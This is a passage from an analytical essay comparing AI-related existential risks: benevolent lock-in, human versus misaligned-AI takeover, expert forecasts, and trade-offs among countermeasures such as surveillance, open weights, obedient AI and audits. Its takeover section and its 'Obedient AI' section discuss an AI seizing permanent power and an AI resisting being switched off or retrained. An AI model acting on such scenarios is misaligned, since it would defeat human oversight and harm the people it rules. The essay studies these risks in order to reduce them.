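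A benevolent ruler might allow progress and freedom in nearly everything and insist only that nobody could ever replace him or his principles. The main objection is that his principles might be wrong. Aristotle thought carefully about ethics but still defended slavery. If a kind and powerful ruler of his time had permanently fixed the best values he knew, slavery might still be lawful. People today probably have moral blind spots too, and later generations could correct them only if they were free to. MacAskill uses this argument in *What We Owe the Future* to warn against locking in any particular set of values soon.

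Opponents of the argument can reply that some commitments deserve to be permanent. Few people want to keep the option of bringing back slavery. Germany's constitution already bars parliament from amending its guarantees of human dignity and democracy, though Germans could in principle adopt a new constitution. Unlike most fixed values, a rule against slavery also protects the people who might point out other mistakes.

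But even good commitments can include harmful details. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in the United States "except as a punishment for crime", and many Americans now want to remove that exception. If AI had been enforcing the original wording since 1865, they could never succeed. A permanent ban on war might save a vast number of lives, but in 1978 it would have prevented Vietnam from removing the Khmer Rouge. The safest rules to make permanent would be narrow ones that protect people's ability to argue, vote and leave. Even these would need an enforcer strong enough to impose them on everyone, and people would have to trust it never to use that power for anything else.

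Whether benevolent lock-in counts as a catastrophe also depends on what would happen otherwise. Give extinction a value of 0 and the best possible future a value of 1. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the ruler's values are right, which leads to the best future, and a 70% chance that they contain a serious mistake, which leads to a future worth 0.2. The expected value of his rule is

$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.44$$

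If humanity could expect a future worth 0.7 without him, his takeover would lose 37% as much value as extinction would, which is below both of Greaves's suggested thresholds. If humanity could expect only 0.4, because of wars or worse rulers, his takeover would be an improvement. All these numbers are invented, but anyone who calls benevolent rule a catastrophe or a rescue needs some estimate of the quantities they stand for. A would-be ruler has a motive to overestimate his own wisdom and the danger of leaving other people free.

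### Takeover by people or by AI

Misaligned AI might also seize permanent power, and people disagree about whether that would be worse than a human dictatorship. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, argues that future AI may live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. He says people fall far short of their own standards, while current models are much more patient, honest and selfless than people are. He also thinks people get more rewards for behaving badly than AI will. Davidson calls the piece a rough note and isn't very confident in it. The version in Forethought's newsletter includes the caveat that future models will get much more training to produce economic output, which could make them less nice.

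In the LessWrong discussion of the piece, one commenter wrote that various people had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover would probably be better in expectation. The commenter also thought readers were reading "might be worse" as "will be worse on average".

Another participant in the discussion expected AI's values to be better than an average human's but much harder to predict. The participant also noted that a takeover would itself be evidence of bad values, since decent people and decent AI systems don't usually seize control of the world.

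An example with made-up scores shows how this could reverse the comparison. Suppose the decency of human beings averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, while that of possible AI systems averages 60 with a standard deviation of 30. If both follow a normal distribution and only the worst 5% of each would attempt a takeover, the average human who attempts it scores

$$50 - 2.06 \times 10 \approx 29$$

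and the average AI scores

$$60 - 2.06 \times 30 \approx -2$$

AI systems would be better than people in general, but an AI that took over would be a worse ruler than a human. This result depends on AI systems varying more than people do. If they varied only as much as people do, the average AI that attempted a takeover would score about 39 and still be the better ruler.

A chatbot's good behavior is weak evidence of how an AI that had taken over the world would act, because its training would have failed in some important way. Ordinary people are not a much better guide to how a world dictator would act, because an average person would be unlikely to seek that power and less likely to gain it than someone ruthless. A human tyrant would probably at least want some people to exist and to enjoy some of the things that people value. But he could also be vindictive or sadistic, whereas an AI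 with strange goals might be indifferent to people, though that could be enough for it to kill them all.

Permanent rule by a human may also be easier to prevent than permanent rule by an AI. A human ruler can be persuaded to change course, form new attachments, lose interest or die before he has made anything permanent. An AI that had seized power to pursue a particular goal would have a reason to preserve that goal from the start.

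## How likely is each route?

No existential catastrophe has happened, so nobody can calculate its probability by counting past cases. Researchers have instead asked specialists and experienced forecasters for their guesses. Most of the guesses about war, engineered disease and misuse of AI date from 2020 to 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so they are partly a record of what people thought then.

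### A survey of AI researchers

The 2020 survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett comes closest to answering this question, because it separated "war" and "misuse" from three scenarios about misaligned AI. Of 135 researchers, 75 replied. They divided 100% probability among the five scenarios and "other", on the assumption that AI had caused an existential catastrophe.

The median share was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for "other". Individual answers varied a lot, so the similar medians don't show that respondents agreed the scenarios were about equally likely. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave 70% or more, and 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. The middle half of the answers spanned 15 to 31 percentage points, depending on the scenario. Respondents' median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

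Survey respondents working in government and policy were somewhat more worried about war and misuse, while those in technical work were more worried about AI pursuing the wrong goals. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the survey, puts the gap at very roughly 15% against 10%.

It is tempting to add the medians for war and misuse together, but medians don't add up the way individual answers do. Three imaginary respondents show why:

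| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 40% | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Second respondent | 5% | 40% | 5% | 50% |
| Third respondent | 5% | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% | 50% |

The three separate medians add up to 15%, although everyone gave the scenarios a total of 50%. In the real survey, the separate medians for the three misalignment scenarios similarly add up to at most 37.5%, but the median respondent gave them a total of 50%. Since each person's answers had to add up to 100%, the median total for war, misuse and "other" must also have been 50%. Martin added the medians and got about 40%, which is too low.

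Averages do add up. War and misuse each got an average of 15% to 18%, so together they got at least 30%.

The survey can't give a separate figure for permanent rule by one actor, because its "misuse" scenario also covered terrorism. Martin read the respondents' descriptions of their "other" scenarios and found that some of these descriptions were also of a world that AI had made stable and extremely bad.

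### From a share to a probability

A share of 12.5% does not mean a 12.5% chance of catastrophe. It has to be multiplied by the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe at all, which Astral Codex Ten reports as about 10% for the median respondent. That gives

$$0.10 \times 0.125 = 0.0125$$

or 1.25%. This is only a rough conversion, because it multiplies two medians that may have come from different people.

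The result also depends on which estimate of overall risk one uses. The respondents' median was about 5% for the next 50 years, which would give 0.6%. It was about 25% if nobody made a directed effort to prevent a catastrophe, which would give 3.1%. Individual estimates of the overall risk ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

All the respondents worked on AI safety or governance, so they were probably more worried than most people. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned participants gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. If one scenario made up the same 12.5% of the overall risk, its probability would be 2.5% for the first group and 0.015% for the second. Disagreement about the overall risk therefore affects the estimate much more than whether the share is 10% or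 15%.

The blog post describes it as surprising that war and misuse didn't get larger shares than speculative scenarios about superintelligence, since people could do terrible things with AI before superintelligence existed. One explanation is that the question was only about existential catastrophes. Someone could think terrorists are quite likely to use AI to kill millions of people, but still give misuse a small share because humanity would probably recover.

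A scenario's share of the total risk can also change when its own likelihood has not. In the survey, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the classic superintelligence scenario since entering the field. If they thought that scenario had become less likely, the shares of the others would have to rise, even if war and misuse were no more likely than before.

### Martin's ratings

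Martin took the survey as his starting point and wrote 13 scenarios of his own, scoring each from 1 to 10 for plausibility and severity. A severity of 10 means the scenario would certainly cause an existential catastrophe if it happened. He says the scores come from "initial intuition and judgement" rather than rigorous evidence.

| Group | Scenarios | Plausibility | Severity | Martin's overall view |
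|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 2 | 4–5 | 7–9 | Moderately plausible, high severity |
| Totalitarianism | 5 | 2–6 | 4–6 | Low plausibility, moderate to high severity |
| Decay | 6 | 2–7 | 2–8 | Highly plausible, low to moderate severity |

The scores are not probabilities. One of his war scenarios, in which a faulty Russian monitoring system sets off a nuclear war with NATO, scores 5 for plausibility and 7 for severity. Reading those as 50% and 70% would imply a 35% chance of existential catastrophe from that scenario alone, far more than he claims. The scores also depend on the assumption that AI will advance gradually and mostly do what people want.

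Martin considers war the biggest threat, because it has often caused enormous destruction and he can see how particular AI technologies would make it more likely. He gives terrorism with AI-designed weapons, which he classes as a decay scenario, 5 for plausibility and 8 for severity. Those scores are much closer to the ones he gives war than to those he gives most other decay scenarios.

Martin's low rating for totalitarianism is less convincing. He argues that totalitarian states are historically rare, and that a global one would need either overwhelming force or extremely effective AI persuasion. But none of his scenarios involves an elected leader using obedient AI to seize a state, as in the coups Davidson and colleagues later described. Historical rarity is also weaker evidence if rulers no longer need the people who used to restrain them. Martin accepts that totalitarianism would be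 more worrying if AI improved very suddenly and remained aligned, though he doesn't think this combination is highly likely.

### Forecasts about nuclear war and engineered disease

The largest set of forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various subjects made predictions and tried to change each other's minds, mostly without success. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median expert gave 6%.

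For the tournament, a catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The median forecasts for 2100 come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* and from Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in the subject |
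|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Catastrophe from engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction from engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |

Superforecasters and specialists both thought that a catastrophe was much more likely than extinction, but they disagreed about how much more. Dividing each group's median probability of extinction by its median probability of catastrophe gives a rough comparison. Superforecasters apparently expected about one in 54 nuclear catastrophes to end in extinction, and specialists about one in 15. For engineered pathogens, the figures were about one in 80 for superforecasters and one in three for specialists.

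For nuclear weapons, much of this disagreement was about nuclear winter. Some forecasters thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic one, while others doubted that even a global war would. They also disagreed about how to count past uses of nuclear weapons. Depending on the definition, there have been zero, one or two relevant uses since 1945, and one team noted that the choice of definition could change the result by a factor of ten or more.

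The specialists' figures for disease come from very few people. The organisers feared that discussing the subject might spread dangerous ideas, so they asked about catastrophe and extinction from engineered pathogens only in short surveys before and after the tournament. Just seven specialists completed the second survey.

The biology specialists' 3% estimate for a catastrophe is hard to reconcile with their median forecast that no biological attack by a state or any other group would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050. They may have expected the danger to come later in the century or from accidents. Williams also suggests that they may have been thinking of an AI releasing a pathogen, or may not have connected the two answers.

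Ord and the superforecasters rank the two dangers in opposite order. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 0.1% from nuclear war and 3.3% from engineered pandemics, which makes engineered pandemics about 33 times as likely to cause one. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction.

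Different definitions can't fully explain this. Ord included collapses from which civilisation never recovers, which should make his figures higher than forecasts of extinction alone. But his figure for nuclear war is less than a fifth of the nuclear specialists' figure for extinction. He gave no separate estimate for permanent dictatorship, and the tournament's definitions of catastrophe and extinction would both exclude a dictatorship that kept people alive.

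### Whose forecasts deserve more trust?

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters and specialists had been about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%.

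This is a reason to distrust the 2022 figures wherever they depend on AI. It doesn't show that they were too low, because better AI could also help countries detect diseases or check false alarms. It also doesn't show which group to believe about extinction, because people who did well on the short-term questions were about as worried about the long term as people who did badly.

Some of the differences may reflect people's general outlook more than their knowledge of a particular danger. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for disease and nuclear weapons. The wording of the question can matter too. A reader discussing the results noted that in a parallel survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages reduced estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute thought the effect was probably smaller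 for the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already formed careful views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.

More recent forecasts cover only part of the subject. The institute's 2025 survey on AI and biology was about epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, a threshold far below extinction.

For war, Burdette and Demelash said in 2025 that a preventive attack over AGI was unlikely, but gave no number. The closest thing to a forecast for permanent rule is still Caplan's 2008 estimate of 5%, which covers a thousand years and was not specifically about AI.

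### Why the figures can't be combined

Adding these figures together would be a mistake. They cover periods of very different lengths, up to a thousand years, and the survey's shares have no time limit. The same disaster could also be counted more than once. If AI provoked a war and one side released an engineered disease, both the "war" scenario and the tournament's figure for pathogens could include the resulting catastrophe. A nuclear war that led to a dictator taking over the world would also fall under two of the routes.

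The tournament's nuclear forecasts and Ord's estimates include wars that would happen even if nobody had invented AI. To assess these routes, we need to know how much AI adds to the risk, but none of the forecasts gives a figure for the risk without AI.

### The least certain steps

Another way to compare the routes is to list the steps each would require and look for the least plausible one.

| Route | What would have to happen | Least certain step |
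|---|---|---|
| Great-power war | AI frightens or misleads leaders; nuclear powers fight a war they would otherwise have avoided; they use much of their arsenals; civilisation never recovers | Civilisation never recovers |
| Mass-casualty weapons | AI helps someone make a contagious weapon; they release it, deliberately or by accident; defences fail; it kills nearly everyone or ruins civilisation for good | It kills nearly everyone or ruins civilisation for good |
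| Permanent rule by one actor | AI can replace soldiers and officials; someone uses it to take power; they gain control of the whole world; nobody ever removes them; the future is far worse as a result | They gain control of the whole world |

The early steps towards a catastrophic war are fairly easy to imagine, because great powers have fought each other before and have come close to nuclear war. The last step, in which civilisation never recovers, has no precedent, and its probability greatly affects the total risk. If AI caused a 5% chance of a large nuclear war this century (an invented figure), a 2% chance that civilisation would never recover would make the existential risk 0.1%, while a 20% chance would make it 1%. Martin's more extreme war scenario avoids the uncertainty about recovery by giving both sides weapons worse than nuclear ones, but he admits that their decision to build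 and use such senseless weapons is the most contentious part.

Terrorists or states that used a disease as a weapon would face a similar obstacle at the last step, because the disease would have to reach every isolated community. RAND's team saw this as the main difficulty. Martin also has doubts about an earlier step, because attackers would have to stay ahead of defenders who also had AI. Better AI could make that earlier step easier without making the last one easier. In the tournament, the gap between the specialists' one in three and the superforecasters' one in 80 suggests that the two groups disagree about the last step even more than they do for nuclear war.

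The most doubtful step towards permanent rule is the third, gaining control of the world. Small groups have seized countries many times, and AI could plausibly make this easier. But controlling the world would mean overcoming rivals with nuclear weapons, and Martin calls successful global conquest the key implausible step in his scenario of a Chinese world dictatorship. Lasting indefinitely would also be hard, though a regime with no rivals would be free of one of the main threats that have ended tyrannies. So if the third step succeeds, the last two are more likely than they are for a war or epidemic, since even a very large one would probably leave survivors who could rebuild.

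## Do measures against one route make another worse?

After the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Congress gave the government wider surveillance powers. It set expiry dates for several of the most disputed powers but kept extending them, and some lasted until 2020. AI could make such powers more useful against terrorists and harder to take back. Martin warns that some dangers from misuse call for "seemingly contradictory approaches", and gives the example of stopping terrorists without creating a permanent surveillance state.

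### Watching everyone

Bostrom argues that if a technology ever let one person destroy a city with common materials, governments would need to catch anyone who began to prepare an attack. Milder measures would fail, because punishment does not deter people who are willing to die and governments cannot restrict materials that are already widely available.

Bostrom calls an extreme version of such a system the "High-tech Panopticon", after a prison design in which one guard can watch every inmate. Everyone would wear a tag around their neck with cameras and microphones. AI would analyse the recordings as they arrive and send anything suspicious to an officer, who could question the wearer or dispatch the police. Bostrom calculated in 2019 that watching the whole world this way would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world economic output.

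Every country would have to take part, because an attacker could prepare a plague in one that refused. Bostrom concludes that some technologies would require a global authority able to overrule states that object on privacy grounds. Such an authority could also stop governments from using those technologies against each other, which domestic surveillance can't do.

Bostrom lists several of the dangers himself and does not claim that these benefits outweigh them. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. A bad world government might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live.

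False alarms would be another problem. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city even if it meant their own death. One in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide. A system that wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000 would flag about 800,000, or 100 for every real plotter. Bostrom expects that after losing a few cities, the public would accept imprisoning innocent people at that rate. A ruler could then add his critics to the list, and outsiders would find it hard to tell them from the other innocent people on it.

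The essay *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want a global catastrophe and that technological development need not continue unchecked. Both points, along with the trial in which AI gave beginners little measurable help in the laboratory, are reasons to doubt that the world needs universal surveillance soon. Surveillance would also have done nothing about the Soviet biological weapons programme, because the state ran it. Universal surveillance would therefore give a future dictator one of his main tools in return for protection against a danger that may not arise. Bostrom's narrower suggestions, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories, have a much better balance of benefits and risks.

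### Open or restricted models

Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download, run and change the model. A terrorist could retrain a copy to remove its safeguards, and the developer couldn't recall it. If developers keep their models on their own computers, they can block dangerous requests, but then they and their governments decide who gets to use the best AI.

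In August 2025 OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, after trying to train a version to be as dangerous as possible. The company reported that this version stayed below its "High" threshold and was at most slightly more capable in biology than existing open models. That comparison is reasonable for one release, but many releases that each add a little danger could together add a lot.

Another approach is to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about hazardous biology from the training data of several small models. The models then resisted long attempts to teach them the missing material, but they could still use it if someone included it in a prompt.

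Restricting models might only delay dangerous uses. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of Los Alamos, argue in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that denying people access to what AI can tell them seems impossible at present. Safeguards are easy to break, open models are not far behind the best closed ones, and the United States can't control what foreign developers release. But if open models reached a dangerous level a year after closed ones, defenders would have a year to use the closed models to fix software or prepare vaccines.

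Open release also gives only limited protection against tyranny. An opposition party facing a president with a million AI strategists would need enough computers to run a comparable number, whereas a terrorist may need only one copy of a model. Open models do let outsiders look for hidden loyalties, and nobody can take the models away from a ruler's critics. Davidson and colleagues propose sharing access to general abilities but not to weapons design, which would keep some of these benefits only if someone other than the ruler controls the access.

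### Obedient AI

Making AI more obedient reduces the danger that it will pursue goals of its own, but it also gives more power to whoever issues the orders. Let $a$ be the chance that developers succeed in making advanced AI obedient, $M$ the risk of catastrophe if they fail, and $U$ the risk from human misuse if they succeed. The total risk is

$$(1-a)M + aU$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that $M$ is 30% and $U$ is 5%. Raising $a$ from 60% to 90% halves the total risk, from 15% to 7.5%, although the part from misuse rises from 3% to 4.5%. Alignment research can therefore make misuse more likely and still be well worth doing. If $U$ were 40%, however, the same progress would increase the total from 36% to 39%. *Against racing to AGI* similarly notes that evidence against a takeover by misaligned AI could be evidence for catastrophic misuse.

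Developers could reduce $U$ by building AI that refuses some orders, as in the proposals for law-following AI. An AI that refused every order it disliked would also be dangerous, because people might be unable to correct its mistakes. As a compromise, the AI could refuse to help with a coup but never resist being switched off or retrained. A plotter could then retrain it to help him, so no single person should be able to order retraining.

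### One project or several

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as *Against racing to AGI* reports. A national project could stop American companies from racing each other and might protect its models better from theft. But China might respond with its own project. The American project would also put the best AI in one place, which is how the coup by an elected leader began in Davidson and colleagues' scenario.

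An international project could end the race between countries too, but it would still be a single target for capture. Suppose rival national projects carry a 4% risk of a catastrophic war and a 1% risk that somebody captures one and uses it to rule the world. A joint project might cut the risk of war to 1% but raise the risk of capture to 5%, which would increase the total from 5% to 6%. If good controls halved the joint project's risk of capture to 2.5%, the total would be 3.5%. These figures are invented and treat the two disasters as equally bad, but they show why the case for a joint project depends on how well it could prevent capture.

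Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how countries could keep separate projects and check that they all follow agreed rules. Each advanced AI chip would contain a security processor that could prove how the chip was being used or block forbidden uses. Countries that didn't trust each other could each supply one of two processors, and the chip would lock if their outputs differed. Rivals could also each build a protective casing, with one inside the other.

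Inspectors would examine a random sample of the chips in great detail. If they examined one chip in 1,000 and somebody had tampered with 1,000 chips, the chance of finding at least one of these would be

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

With 3,000 tampered chips, it would be about 95%.

Nobody has built a system that rival powers trust in this way, and one party might be able to take control of such a system. Aarne and Petrie warn that if one bloc designed the processors that governed another's chips, it might be able to use hidden flaws to restrict those chips in unexpected ways. This is a strong argument for having rivals check each other's designs, even though the checks would make the chips more expensive.

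### Must a responsible state get there first?

Supporters of racing may agree that AGI is dangerous and still think that letting a rival build it first would be worse. According to *Against racing to AGI*, they assume that:

- somebody could build AGI soon;
- whoever controlled it would gain a decisive strategic advantage;
- other countries' security would depend on who that was;
- at least one rival is racing or is likely to start.

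If all this is true, a democracy that slows down may hand the world to a dictatorship. Supporters can add that slowing down would also delay safety research, because researchers need advanced models both to study and to use as assistants. At the signing of a White House accord on AI in September 2026, Donald Trump said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

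Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is against a country's own interests. Winning the race with an obedient AGI would not prevent misuse or a preventive war. Preventing either takes laws, treaties and public debate, which better AI can't speed up much. Safety tests are also of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails one. If racing doubled the speed of development, researchers would have half as long to learn from each generation of models before the next replaced it.

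A game between two countries illustrates the argument. The table shows what one country gets in each case as the payoffs change.

| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Counting the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

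The top row is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one in Abraham and colleagues' model, and counting the risks of a race does not change this. It becomes a coordination game only once racing alone is less attractive than holding back together, as in the bottom row. If a country thinks its rival will race with probability $r$, holding back is then better when

$$5(1-r) > 3(1-r) + r$$

or when $r$ is below two-thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the payoffs to matter, so the exact threshold means little. But a country that is sure its rival will race still does better by racing in every row. They avoid taking a position on that case, partly because a catastrophe such as human extinction might be worse than a rival's victory.

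Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no rival is certain to race and that racing makes rivals more likely to race. They wrote in 2025 that the United States and China were not yet racing, since governments were investing relatively little and many advanced models were open. Trump's remarks make that harder to believe now. The bottom row also assumes that countries can verify and enforce an agreement, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit there are few concrete proposals for enforcement.

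So this argument is stronger against starting a race than against staying in one that has already begun. The claim that a responsible state must win the race also depends on that state staying responsible, which a coup could prevent.

### Measures with fewer conflicts

Some measures would reduce one danger without making the others much worse. For example, companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and verify the customer's identity. This helps against both terrorists and careless hobbyists, and it involves monitoring certain purchases rather than the whole population.

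Most countries have left such screening voluntary. Many large suppliers do it through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, founded in 2009. In 2024 the American government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen their orders. Trump ordered officials in May 2025 to revise or replace these rules within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.

Some evidence suggests that suppliers can keep screening up to date. A team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The update does not help with suppliers that don't screen, and a state with its own laboratories could avoid screening.

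Pandemic defences such as vaccines, masks and clean air work against a disease whoever made it, and against natural outbreaks too. The evidence for vaccines is strong. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that Covid vaccines prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year of use. Defences may slightly increase one danger, because a government that could protect its own people might be more willing to use a biological weapon. Sharing the defences with other countries would reduce that temptation.

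Generous and colleagues suggest a distributed system of rapid countermeasures, similar to traditional civil defence, but note that governments have been very reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never arise. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, the type researchers can redesign fastest. Countries adopted a global pandemic agreement in May 2025, but it can't take effect until they agree on how to share samples of dangerous organisms and 60 of them ratify it.

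Crisis hotlines could help prevent an accidental war without giving anyone much extra power. Washington and Moscow have had one since 1963, and their leaders used it during the 1967 Middle East war to explain what their fleets were doing. The United States and China have had a defence telephone link since 2008, and in September 2026 Washington announced a separate channel for AI incidents. But a hotline only helps if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. AI could also leave leaders too little time to call.

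In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recommend that rivals share information about military AI even if they can't yet agree on limits. By measuring neutrons from the warheads, inspectors under a Cold War treaty could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. Inspectors have no comparable test for a dangerous AI system. Nuclear arms control is itself in poor condition, since New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

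Developers can also give vetted defenders access to a powerful model before releasing it more widely. An order Trump signed in June 2026 encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of early access, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Anthropic had limited its Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners, including banks and large technology companies, and added another 150 organisations on the day Trump signed the order, Fortune (2026) reported. Mozilla's repairs to Firefox show that such access can be useful, but not how many attacks it prevents.

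Early access to new models is a risk if the government receives it in secret. A president could use even a thirty-day lead against his opponents as well as against hackers. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump in September to publish the rules behind his June order, which cover the government's priority access. Publishing them and giving the legislature the same access would reduce the danger without delaying defenders against hackers.

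### Outside audit and the White House accord

Outside auditors could look for dangerous knowledge, poor security and hidden loyalties, so they could help against both terrorism and coups. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, includes a voluntary commitment to such audits. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight:

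- controls inside each company to monitor models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test the models. IANS reports that the text leaves open the possibility that the commitments will later become law. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. At its first meeting, the group asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of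 models, as RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reported.

Much of the accord had not yet taken effect in early December, so it is too early to know whether it works. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the January date. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report shows that outsiders can find weaknesses in a company's safety claims, but not that a company would delay a profitable model because of them.

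The accord should help most against weapons, because it names biological and chemical dangers. The companies also promise to monitor failures of alignment, and an auditor might treat a hidden loyalty as one, but only if the audit looks for it. The accord does not bind Chinese developers or give China a way to check American ones, so it does little to slow a race. Its audits cover the companies but not the government, so they would not restrain a president who wanted to use the companies' AI to stay in power.
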